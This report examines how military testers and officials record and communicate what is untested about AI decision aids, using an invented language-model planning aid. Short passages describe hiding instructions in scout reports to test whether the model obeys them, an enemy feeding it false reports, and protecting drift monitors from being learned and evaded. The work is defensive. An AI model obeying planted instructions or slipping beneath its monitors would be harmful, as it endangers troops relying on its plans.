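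The treaty sets no standard for how much evidence is enough. Suppose a target-recognition weapon has been tested only in desert, and the army expects to use it in jungle. The reviewer cannot tell how often it would mistake a lorry full of refugees under trees for a military vehicle. They can ask for jungle tests, approve the weapon for desert use only, or withhold approval. A restricted approval fits the wording of Article 36 well, because the article refers to "some or all circumstances". An unrestricted approval would be hard to defend, because nobody would have determined whether the weapon could lawfully be used in jungle.

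A restriction works only if it reaches the unit and the unit can follow it. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states go further and ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This is a proposal for new law, but it would prohibit weapons because their behaviour is not understood well enough, much as the British aviation rules do.

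The United Kingdom described its practice in *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016). Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out the reviews and advise as a weapon moves through the purchasing process. States rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how often a reviewer has restricted a weapon for lack of evidence.

The AI policy requires every project, not only those involving weapons, to seek legal advice at the start and at any relevant later stage. Projects must also tell the relevant people about any controls that keep the system's use lawful. Teams must analyse which tasks belong to people and which to the AI, partly to supply evidence for legal reviews. The planning aid is probably not a weapon, means or method of warfare, so it would not need an Article 36 review, but its team would still have to seek legal advice.

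### The planning aid under British rules

Suppose that the invented brigade is British. The project team would assess the aid's ethical risk and inform the Army's senior AI officer if that risk was medium or high. *The UK's AI Principles*, another page from the training tool, includes questions about how a system might fail, who would suffer, how people might misuse it and what would happen if nobody used it. In answering the last question, the team records the harm that waiting could do, so the file includes the argument for speed.

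The policy would also let the team argue that the aid is no more dangerous than the method it replaces, and the policy itself gives route planning as an example. To make that argument, the team needs to know how often officers get a night timetable wrong without help, which nobody in the invented case has measured. Suppose officers working by hand made errors in five of the contractor's 50 night problems, and the aid made errors in ten. Two equally good planners would show a gap at least that large by chance about one time in five, so the team would need more problems before it could say which was worse. The contractor's problems also don't cover mountain roads.

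The British and US files would differ in several ways.

| Would the file or the plan include this? | British AI policy | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to tell everyone involved in operating the aid about the uncertainty | Yes | No; the test report lists limitations, but the commander is not a named recipient |
| Acceptance of the risk by the receiving organisation | Yes, from its senior AI officer | Yes for an urgent release; otherwise a user representative concurs with Serious and High risks |
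| Legal advice on a planning aid | Yes | Not under the weapons directive |
| A label on each plan saying that AI helped to produce it | Yes | Not under the safety standard or the testing instructions |
| Each way the test fell short, with its expected effect on the evaluation | Not in the published part | Yes |
| Unfinished software-safety work, with a risk level attached | Not in the published part | Yes |

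Some of the British gaps may be smaller than they look, because Part 2 could require more and other British safety standards also require evidence. Under the published rules, though, a British file would show more clearly who knew about the uncertainty, while a US file would be clearer about what the testers had left out. An army could easily combine the two by attaching a US-style list of test limitations to a British-style acceptance.

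Neither file would mention the aid's fault with out-of-order reports, but a team might find it by following the British policy. Under that policy, when AI advises an operator, the team should identify other sources of the same information and where they come from. An engineer doing this for unit locations might find two reports that disagree and ask which one the aid uses.

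## What are commanders told about what remains unknown?

American commanders can receive a written account of what testers did not try, but most test documents go to the officials who buy equipment. A unit that gets a system in a hurry is most likely to see such an account, because the Army's test command writes a short report for the headquarters receiving it. An officer who logs in to an approved language model may get only a training course and whatever the supplier has published online.

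### Capabilities and limitations reports

The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC) uses a capabilities and limitations report to tell a receiving command what a quickly fielded system can and cannot do. *An Analysis of Test and Evaluation in Rapid Acquisition Programs* (Tharp and Voinier, 2015) describes how ATEC prepares one. A programme manager who has to meet an urgent request asks ATEC for support and pays for it. An ATEC team plans the tests, uses results from developmental testing and has soldiers try the equipment at least once. Its nine-part report then covers the reason for the evaluation, a summary, the need that the equipment meets, how the system works, where the data came from, the limitations of the tests, what the evaluators observed, how a unit should use the equipment, and what the team recommends.

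The test limitations give a commander a list of known unknowns. The team also recommends how the unit should use the equipment, which testers don't have to do when they list limitations in an ordinary operational test report. For example, the team can turn "We did not test this in mountains" into "do not rely on this in mountains".

The headquarters taking the equipment then signs a memorandum of acceptance for a stated type and quantity, usually through a general or senior civilian. The commander of the hypothetical brigade would be a colonel, so someone more senior would probably accept the planning aid. The colonel would see the report only if that headquarters passed it down.

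Tharp and Voinier's main example is the Duke, a jammer that stops insurgents from setting off roadside bombs by radio. Before the first units deployed with it, Army evaluators ran a capabilities and limitations test against the most important known threats in a realistic setting. The enemy kept changing its triggers, so the programme kept changing the jammer's settings and retesting it, and ATEC issued a report on the third version in 2010. A language model that its supplier replaces every four months needs the same repeated testing and reporting. The jammer was easier to test, though, because testers could list the signals it had to block. Both programmes in the study became permanent, so the process probably worked better for them than it usually does.

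No capabilities and limitations report on an AI system appears to be public. ATEC has good reason to keep such reports from an enemy, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how it describes the untested behaviour of a language model. The Army may not have much practice at describing such behaviour. In *Army Seeks Solutions for Evaluating New Technologies*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, an ATEC officer tells a conference panel how unusual it was to evaluate AI and data meshes, which the Army had not fielded before.

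It is also unclear whether the Army still requires these reports. *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* (McCallum, 2026) describes a policy that in July replaced the Army's process for releasing equipment to units. Portfolio acquisition executives, who each manage a group of programmes, now make the release decision. Programme teams used to start with a long checklist and argue for removing items, but they now start with an empty list, add the requirements they consider relevant, and agree with safety and test officials on the evidence they will need.

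The Army tried this for six months with 26 programmes and called it a clear success, mainly because the teams had less paperwork and got faster decisions. McCallum, who leads the Army's work on equipment releases, gives no figures on how well informed the receiving units were and doesn't say whether an urgent release still needs a capabilities and limitations report. ATEC helped to design the policy and may insist on one. If it doesn't, a programme could field the invented aid without a report because nobody had added it to the list.

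### Safety releases, manuals and test reports

Soldiers who try equipment that the Army has not formally adopted get a safety release. ATEC's *Safety Verification*, an archived web page that quotes a 2007 regulation, defines this as a document that lists the system's specific hazards, operating limits and precautions. Before writing one, ATEC asks who will use the equipment, how they will train, and what weather and terrain they will meet. These questions are also worth asking about a language model. But the page's examples of hazards are mostly physical, such as electric shock, noise and moving parts, so a similar release for a language model might cover the laptop's battery but omit the danger of the model giving wrong information about a minefield.

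The Safety Release has recently become more useful to commanders. Sumpter (2025), in *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*, explains that evaluators now rate each hazard twice, with and without its safeguard. For the invented aid, a commander would see the earlier estimates of the chance of a fatal crash, 33% without the manual recalculation and 2% with it, and would know how much safety depends on a tired officer doing that recalculation. The figures would need a warning that they are partly guesswork.

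Sumpter, who was technical director of the Army's evaluation centre, also reports that ATEC has delegated signatures, waived some releases and begun addressing others to a higher headquarters. Any Army user with a Common Access Card can search an archive of releases. Addressing one release to a division avoids writing one for each brigade, but the brigades then have to be told about it or know to search for it.

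Commanders may also get test results faster. Gaydon and Barrett (2026), ATEC's commanding general and a senior civilian colleague, write in *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* that evaluators now brief early results within seven days of an operational event and publish the full report within 60. If the invented brigade's exercise ended ten weeks before it deployed, the briefing would arrive nine weeks before deployment and the full report ten days before. Only the briefing would come early enough to change the training plan, so it needs to include the untested conditions.

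Gaydon and Barrett say that safety releases give commanders a clear account of hazards, consequences, safeguards and residual risk. They are describing their own organisation, and they discuss experiments more than operations. They present the wider evaluation campaigns as a way to answer senior Army leaders' questions about what they need to know, where they can accept risk and what they can put off. A brigade commander has similar questions but different decisions to make, such as whether to use the aid tonight. ATEC also now accepts test data from vendors, universities and unit training, which could fill gaps if readers can tell which results came from the company selling the system.

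Full evaluation reports have traditionally been written for readers other than commanders. The U.S. Army's 2006 test regulation, for example, told evaluators to give their advice on test adequacy and system performance to the officials who decide whether a programme moves to its next stage. A commander could still learn a lot from such a report.

Operating manuals and training reach more users than any test report. The programme office usually produces both, often with the contractor, to explain how to use the system. Operators learn the system's limits, but not necessarily whether a limit comes from a measured failure or a lack of testing. The Department of Defense's AI manual for operational testers requires test agencies to evaluate the instructions users receive. Test agencies must also evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and whether they can predict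 what the system will do outside its expected range of performance. These are the right things to measure for a planning aid, but the manual excludes generative AI.

| Document | Who writes it | What it contains on untested conditions | Does a commander normally see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and limitations report | ATEC | A section on test limitations, with advice on use | The receiving headquarters does; the unit depends on it |
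| Safety release | ATEC | Hazards and limits for a stated use | Yes, in tests and experiments |
| Safety confirmation, which supports a decision to field | ATEC | Remaining hazards and whether the system met its safety requirements | Only if it is part of another document, such as a capabilities and limitations report |
| Full evaluation report | ATEC | Test adequacy and limitations | Not as its main reader |
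| Manual and training | Programme office, often with the contractor | Usually limits on use, without the evidence | Yes |
| Model card | Developer | The conditions of the developer's tests; readers must work out the gaps | Rarely, since it is part of the test strategy |
| System card | Commercial developer | General weaknesses, with little on military tasks | Only by looking for it |

Even a good report becomes outdated as people find new uses for a system. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), all US combatant commands use the Maven Smart System to analyse intelligence and operational data, and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgets. A warning about how well it finds targets would be little help to an officer using it to forecast ammunition stocks.

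A commander with a question about a new use would do better with a person to ask. *Beyond Targeting*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET, recommends placing data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands to help develop and deploy AI decision aids. Such a team could test the planning aid on 60 mountain problems before the brigade left. However, the proposal covers only the highest headquarters, several levels above a brigade.

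### What a supplier's documents can tell a brigade

Commercial developers often publish a system card with a major model. It is longer than a model card and usually covers the developer's own tests for dangerous abilities, invented facts and resistance to misuse. These results can help military testers decide what to test. If a supplier reports that its model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in the documents it reads, testers should check the planning aid by hiding instructions in a scout's report. The card also identifies the model version, so a programme can tell whether its own test results still apply.

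Commanders can't get an error rate for the brigade's work from the supplier's tests. The supplier tested the model on general questions, without the army's movement tables, the software that inserts reports and map data, or an enemy trying to mislead the model. A high score on a public mathematics test would not have shown that the aid in the invented example gets one in five night timetables wrong.

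The supplier's claims also need checking. Tharp and Voinier describe a Pentagon kit for finding chemical and radiological hazards that combined commercial and government equipment. Units had asked for it urgently, and the programme team hoped to go straight to initial production. When the team could not verify many of the manufacturers' claims, it moved the programme back a stage and sent the equipment to test centres across the country. A programme can do the same when it cannot verify a supplier's claims about a language model.

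Suppliers sometimes go further and refuse to allow a use. In a contract dispute in February 2026, the Pentagon wanted terms that permitted any lawful use, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. The company objected to mass surveillance mainly on grounds of civil liberties. Pentagon officials said that they had no interest in either use, and that a private company should not decide how the military operates. When the talks failed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

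The argument was mostly about who sets the rules, but Amodei also made a claim about performance that testers could examine. His warning was too general to help a commander because it gave no error rate, task or conditions. The Pentagon could have rejected the contract limit and still asked for the evidence behind the warning. A unit would benefit from hearing about both the failures suppliers see across millions of users and those military testers see on military tasks.

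### A known weakness in the Patriot system

Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April a Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Patriot is a conventional but highly automated air-defence system, and its computer had classified each aircraft as an incoming missile.

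The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as the military had already seen in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly. It also found that Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

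The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, which the Ministry of Defence summarised in 2004, found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at what looked like a missile coming towards them. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general and had covered too little about spotting false alarms. Their battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. The Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed too, so better Patriot equipment might not have saved it.

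The exercises had produced the information, but it did not shape the rules for firing, the displays or the training. A paragraph in a report would not have been much use to a crew with one minute to act. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system, which would require new software, displays and training. An officer reviewing the planning aid's drafts usually has more than a minute, so a written warning is more likely to help. It will still do little if the screen hides the information needed to act on it.

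### Do warnings change decisions?

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) gave national-security professionals descriptions of risky proposals, with the chances expressed in words for some and in numbers for others. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support the risky action and more interested in gathering further information. The study was testing a fear, held by many officials, that a figure such as "60%" makes a guess look like a fact and encourages rash decisions.

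This is good evidence for writing "wrong in 10 of 50 night problems" instead of "some errors at night". But the experiment used written scenarios, where a bad choice had no real consequences. The researchers also found that numbers made people more overconfident when they had to estimate the chances themselves, especially those who were worst at estimating. A test agency should therefore give commanders figures from actual trials and not invent a percentage for the mountains, where it has no data.

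Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a security context, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. How the adviser was described also made a difference.

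The participants were members of the public, so trained officers may behave differently. Even so, the result suggests that an army that gives everyone a short introductory course on AI could move people from distrust to overconfidence. A better course would have officers work through drafts that contain real errors, so that they learn what a bad draft looks like.

Warnings can also appear with each answer. In a 2024 experiment titled "I'm Not Sure, But...", Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

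*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. The overestimate shrank when the researchers changed the explanations to match the model's own measured confidence. That confidence is useful only if it falls when the model is wrong. Nothing would lower the planning aid's confidence in an outdated location, because the location would come from a genuine report.

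Research on model cards has concentrated on what developers write in them. No published experiment appears to have tested whether officers who read a model card catch more of the model's mistakes. Richard and colleagues warn that an operator's presence does not guarantee oversight, and that people can adjust how much they rely on a system only if they know how well it normally performs. A brigade commander who has never seen a system's night error rate, for example, lacks the information needed to decide how much to rely on it at night.

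### Two statements for the planning aid

Here is a vague statement that might accompany the invented planning aid:

> The aid performed well in developmental and operational testing, but its performance may vary in some environments. Users should use appropriate judgement and check its outputs as necessary.

This is all true and would protect the programme office if something went wrong. But a commander could not use it to decide anything, because it doesn't name the environments or the outputs to verify, or explain how to verify them. The next version, also invented, uses the same test results.

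| Item | Statement to the brigade |
|---|---|
| What we tested | The contractor ran 400 written problems once each. One trained staff used the aid for 30 sessions on temperate lowland with a working network. |
| What we did not test | Mountains, arctic terrain or cities; false reports planted by an enemy; allied reports in other languages; network failures; the same problem run more than once; any other version of the model. We cannot give an error rate for any of these. **You are deploying to mountains, so treat every timetable as untested.** |
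| Failures we saw | The aid overstated the speed of supply columns in 10 of 50 night problems. |
| Failures we did not see | No draft crossed a marked minefield in 400 problems, but the true rate could be as high as 1 in 130. No draft put a unit in the wrong place in 30 sessions, but this could still happen in 1 session in 10. |
| Signs of trouble | A column moves faster than the movement tables allow. A unit appears somewhere that its latest report does not put it. The same request produces very different plans. |
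| Checks you must make | Recalculate every timetable from the movement tables, then adjust it for the state of the road. Compare every unit's location with its latest report, going by the time someone wrote the report and not the time it arrived. Check every route against the current minefield map. |
| If you find an error | Stop using the draft, save it and send it to the owner the same day. |
| Owner and date | The programme's test lead. Issued 5 October 2026. Review by 11 January 2027, or as soon as the supplier changes the model. |

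The statement is about a page long, and the testers could write it in an afternoon because it needs no new data. Most of it comes from the list of test limitations and the contractor's results. The commander can use it to decide whether to allow the aid, and the staff can pin it beside the screen.

The testers' statement could also protect the brigade from a fault they don't know about, in which the aid uses outdated locations when reports arrive out of order. They did know that 30 sessions without a misplaced unit are weak evidence, so they included an upper limit of one session in ten for such errors and asked officers to check locations. An officer who follows that instruction will catch the outdated location, because it specifies when the report was written. A tester could easily have left out that detail, and officers who went by arrival time would then repeat the aid's mistake.

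If officers have to verify every timetable, location and route, the aid may save them little time, and they will be tempted to skip the checks on a busy night. The programme could move the simplest checks into software and leave the staff with those that need judgement. The commander might also reasonably conclude that the aid is not worth using until the agency has tested it on mountain maps.

The Army could cheaply test whether the longer statement works. It could give each version to a different group of staff officers, plant the same 20 errors in the drafts each group reviews, and count how many each group catches. Suppose the group with the vague statement caught 10 and the other group caught 16. If the statements made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten, so the Army would need more planted errors or more groups before relying on the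 result.

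## When does an acceptance of risk expire?

An official who accepts a risk relies on evidence about one version of a system in certain conditions. If either changes, the evidence may no longer apply, even though the signed acceptance is still valid. Under US rules, officials mostly reopen a decision when a date passes or when a programme reports a change. The test evidence for an AI system can stop applying without either happening.

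Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, counts evidence only if it is valid and still applies. These are separate conditions, because a test report can be genuine and in date but describe an earlier version of the system. Shajari writes about software agents in general, with a trading agent as the main example, but the distinction suits military test reports well.

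### How test evidence goes out of date

A new model version is the most obvious reason for an acceptance of risk to expire, but new standing instructions or tools can have the same effect without a new version number.

Accumulated memory is harder to spot because it builds up without anyone changing the system. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that maintains a picture of shipping across changes of watch. It passes its inferences to the next officer along with real observations, without marking which is which. The software has not changed, so no rule requires a retest, but the system now acts on material that did not exist when testers examined it. Freezing its memory would keep the evidence current but remove much of the system's usefulness. The invented planning aid avoids this problem because it keeps no memory between sessions.

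Evidence can also become outdated when only the system's surroundings change. In Shajari's example, testers have evaluated a trading agent under certain assumptions about market volatility. A severe disruption breaks those assumptions, while the agent's model, tools and login stay the same. The hypothetical brigade's move from lowland to mountains is a similar case.

An adaptive enemy is worse than a change of terrain because the enemy looks for conditions the testers missed. An enemy who captured a laptop running the invented aid could feed it false and late reports until it produced a bad plan, and might find its fault with out-of-order reports before the programme's staff did.

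### An update to the planning aid

Suppose the supplier replaces the commercial model in the hypothetical aid six weeks into the deployment. The new version writes shorter drafts that no longer give the time of the report behind each unit's location. The brigade's officers had used those times to check the locations. The aid may make no more errors than before, but the officers will probably catch fewer of them.

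| Document | Still in force after the update? | Does its evidence describe the new version? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to operate | Yes, if the programme reports the change and the security controls still work | Mostly, because logins, encryption and logs sit outside the model |
| Acceptance of the night-movement risk | Yes, unless the file names the model version | No; the ten errors in 50 problems came from the old version |
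| Operational test report | Yes, as a record of the exercise | No; the agency listed other versions as a known unknown |
| One-page statement to the brigade | No; it calls for a review when the supplier changes the model | No |

The signatures on the first three documents are all in order, but only the statement to the brigade prompts anyone to review the risk again, because its writer tied it to the supplier's updates as well as to a date. That review still depends on somebody telling the brigade that the model has changed.

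### Ways to reopen a decision

Testers and officials have several ways to notice that evidence has gone stale. All of them need a threshold, and few published thresholds exist.

| Mechanism | What someone measures | Threshold needed | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest triggers and a monitoring plan | Changes to the design, data feeds, surroundings or threat | A list of changes that require new tests | Whether programmes write specific triggers and act on them |
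| Continuous authorization | Security controls or, in Shajari's design, the evidence behind each permission | The least evidence that justifies each permission | Whether Shajari's design works outside simulated trading |
| Time-limited acceptance | The calendar | An end date | Whether the date matches how fast the evidence ages |
| Re-accreditation triggered by behaviour | How far behaviour departs from its normal variation | A departure large enough to suspend use | Which departures matter in a real headquarters |
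| Frozen reference copy | Differences between the fielded system and a preserved copy | The largest acceptable difference | Whether it works under operational conditions |

The Department of Defense's AI manual for operational testers has the clearest official rules on retesting. The programme manager must set criteria that will trigger further testing and reporting after fielding. The test strategy must include a monitoring plan and name the measures that testers will need to repeat as sensors, data feeds and threats change. The manual also requires test organisations to support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode. It leaves the criteria to each programme. It also excludes generative AI, so it does not bind the invented aid's programme. A sensible trigger for the aid would be a move to terrain where it has not been tested, and that trigger would be met on the day the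 brigade arrived.

The Pentagon's continuous authorization monitors security controls. Shajari's version would also adjust what an agent may do. A person sets the maximum authority, and the software grants only as much as current evidence supports. If the evidence weakens, a trading agent might have to seek approval for each order, or only make recommendations, until new evidence supports restoring its authority.

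Each change in authority also gets a new number. For example, the system might approve an order under number 41 and place it in a queue. If new evidence then leads to a lower trading limit for the agent, the number rises to 42. A checkpoint just before orders reach the market rejects the old order, which then needs fresh approval. Shajari tested these rules in controlled scenarios with a simulated broker and does not claim that they prevent harm in other fields. In a headquarters, a checkpoint also could not recall a timetable that an officer had already printed.

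An end date is much simpler, and it works even when nobody is monitoring the system. However, a yearly review would examine only one in three versions of a model that changes every four months. An end date also does little if the official can renew by signing the same file again, so renewal should require evidence gathered since the last signature.

A system's behaviour could trigger re-accreditation without a scheduled date or a declared change. Richard and colleagues take the idea from recent work modelled on aviation and nuclear power. Testers establish how much results vary between identical runs, and software then compares the system's recent behaviour with that range. The paper cites a monitor that detected four kinds of anomaly faster than fixed thresholds did, including agents drifting from their goals and sudden rises in cost.

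That monitor continually adjusts its baseline, which can hide a slow decline. If a monitor compares each month only with the month before and ignores changes smaller than one percentage point, an error rate that rises by half a point a month can go from 1% to 7% in a year without an alarm. Richard and colleagues therefore want a fixed reference as well, and want the thresholds protected so that an enemy cannot learn how to stay beneath them. They regard calibration as a primary unresolved issue, since nobody knows which changes in behaviour should lead to a retest, a return to an earlier version or withdrawal from service.

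The programme keeps a frozen copy of the system as testers certified it, including its starting memory, as a fixed reference. It periodically gives the copy a sample of the inputs that the fielded system receives. Richard and colleagues propose this method to show how far accumulated memory has moved a system from its certified state. The programme could also use it to compare an old model with a supplier's replacement.

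For the invented aid, software could compare the location of each unit and the arrival time of each column in the two sets of drafts. Where the two versions agree, both are right or both are wrong, so officers would need to grade only the cases where they differ to find any rise in errors. But drafts may also vary between runs of a single version, so the programme must first run the frozen copy twice on the same inputs and compare the results. If those two runs differ on 8% of locations, a 9% difference between the frozen copy and the new version means little.

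Both versions may use the outdated location when reports arrive out of order, in which case comparing them would not reveal the fault. The comparison also requires a contract that lets the programme keep the old model, because the supplier withdraws each version soon after replacing it. Without that right, the programme would have neither a reference copy nor an earlier version to return to, and the staff would have to plan by hand.

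### Giving uncertainty an owner and an end

Some questions will remain open however well a programme monitors its system. Richard and colleagues propose giving this residual uncertainty a defined expiry condition and an owner, but they do not set out a form for doing so. The entries below show how a programme might do this for the invented aid.

| What nobody knows | Acceptance ends when | Owner | What happens then |
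|---|---|---|---|
| How often timetables are wrong on mountain roads | Testers finish 60 mountain problems, or on 11 January 2027 | The programme's test lead | The accepting command sees the results; without results, the staff stop using the timetables |
| Whether false reports mislead the aid | Intelligence staff confirm that the enemy is planting reports | The brigade's intelligence officer | The staff stop using the aid for routes in that area |
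| Whether a new model version is worse | The supplier announces a replacement | The programme manager | The old version stays in use until the new one passes agreed tests |
| What other faults exist | An officer finds a serious error of a new type | The programme's test lead | The programme investigates and tells the accepting command |

The last entry covers gaps that nobody has noticed, and the first sign of one can end the acceptance. In the invented case, a misplaced unit would lead the programme to examine how the aid chooses between conflicting reports.

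The owner should be a post rather than a named person, because officers change jobs. The owner needs the money to order a test or the authority to stop the use. Otherwise the entry only identifies someone to blame. A different official should accept the risk, because the person responsible for closing a gap has an interest in calling it closed.

A commander might object that an expiry could remove a useful tool in the middle of an operation. The programme can limit that danger by deciding beforehand which functions will lapse. If the mountain tests are late, for example, the staff can lose the aid's timetables but keep its other drafts.

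### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already has a procedure for AI that changes after approval. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorization for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA can approve specific future changes together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts for such a plan:

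- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

The manufacturer can then make a listed change without asking the FDA again if it follows the protocol and records the result. It will probably need a new authorization if the change is not listed or the new version misses a pass mark, and it will generally need one to change the plan itself. Ignoring an approved plan can put the device in violation of the law, and the FDA may then seize it or seek a court order. The 2024 guidance mostly does not bind manufacturers, though the plans have a basis in statute. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current edition, keeps the three parts.

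The FDA also wants labels to tell users that the device has such a plan and that updates may change its performance. As the manufacturer makes changes, it should update the label with the device's current performance and explain how it will inform users about the changes, for example through a version history. The letter of authorization identifies the plan by title and version number.

For the invented aid, the Army could approve replacement versions of the same model in advance, provided each one passes the contractor's 400 problems, the 60 mountain problems and a check on how well officers catch planted errors. The brigade would receive the results with the update. Connecting the aid to artillery, adding memory or switching suppliers would need a new decision. Agreeing on the tests beforehand would also make the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models easier to meet safely.

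But the FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A medical device company usually knows which part of its software it intends to alter. The aid's programme receives a whole new model from a supplier, perhaps with little explanation, so it could write a good protocol but describe the change only vaguely. A device also has a stated medical purpose, whereas a staff officer can type any request into the aid.

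The FDA's independence would be harder to copy, because the FDA does not buy the devices it regulates. In the Army, the same chain of command may want the new version, set the pass marks and judge the result. An independent test agency could restore some of the separation between buyer and evaluator by controlling the test problems and grading the answers.

A company that seeks FDA clearance for a device on the grounds that it resembles an existing one must compare the new device with the version of the existing device that the FDA authorized, before any changes under the plan. A series of small declines therefore cannot lower the standard unnoticed. The aid's programme should likewise compare every new model with both the previous model and the version that the independent agency tested.

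### How long a worse model could go unnoticed

Suppose that 1% of the old version's outputs contain a serious error, such as a unit in the wrong place, and that 3% of the new version's do. The programme wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it knows the old rate exactly, officers need to review 262 independent outputs and raise the alarm at the sixth serious error. Six or more errors would occur just under 5% of the time at the old rate and 80% of the time at the new rate.

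During the exercise the invented staff ran 30 sessions in two weeks, or 15 a week. Each session produces three drafts, but all three start from the same reports and may share an error, so the cautious approach is to count a session as one output. The 262 sessions would then take about 17 and a half weeks, or four months, compared with six weeks if the three drafts were independent. About eight sessions would have produced a serious error by the end of the four-month review. The supplier replaces the model every four months, so the brigade could be finishing its review just as the next version arrived.

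Even this is optimistic, because nobody knows the old rate exactly. The 30 sessions without a misplaced unit are compatible with a true rate as high as 9.5%. If the programme has to estimate both rates from equal samples, it needs about 600 outputs from each version. Collecting the new version's outputs alone would take the brigade 40 weeks.

Larger changes show up much sooner. If the rate jumped from 1% to 10%, an alarm set to go off at the second error would have the same chance of detecting the change within 29 sessions, which the staff could run in two weeks. Monitoring by a single brigade can therefore catch a very bad update but will usually be too slow to catch a moderately bad one.

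Testing the update on stored problems is faster. At 20 minutes a draft, four former staff officers could grade 262 drafts in under three working days, before the update reached the brigade. Their result would apply only to the kinds of problem in the store, so the programme should keep adding problems from the field, including every case in which the aid has failed. Several brigades using the same version could also pool their reviews, but because their terrain differs, pooling might hide a fault that affects only one of them.

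### Who hears when something goes wrong

Safety staff would probably investigate a fatal crash, and security staff and the authorizing official would probably deal with a network break-in. If an officer notices and corrects a bad plan made with a language model, there may be no report at all. No published US rule appears to require anyone to tell the official who accepted the risk of using the model as a planning aid that it gave bad advice.

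The manual for operational testers requires records of unexpected outcomes but does not name the risk acceptance authority as a recipient.

The system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, comes closer. It requires the programme office to keep tracking hazards after fielding and to seek a new acceptance if a known hazard proves more dangerous than first assessed. But it covers only accidents, and it works only if the programme office hears about the problem.

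The most useful errors to report are the ones officers correct. If officers catch nine bad drafts out of ten, a system that records only errors that cause harm will miss 90% of the evidence. Officers have reasons not to report the errors they catch, since the plan turned out fine, the form takes time and reporting may look like admitting carelessness. A button that saves the draft, its source reports and the model version would remove most of the work. The programme could later replay the saved case through a new version of the model or a frozen copy.

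Each report should also identify the accepted risk it concerns, so that someone can compare what the official expected with what happened. In the invented case, the official accepted the night-movement risk on an estimate that two faulty timetables would reach drivers in 200 night moves. Suppose two reached drivers in the first 30 moves. If the estimate were right, two or more would reach drivers that early only about one time in 28. The official should see the figure and decide again, and the brigade should stop using the aid's night timetables in the meantime. If the reports stay with the brigade, the file will still show the original estimate.
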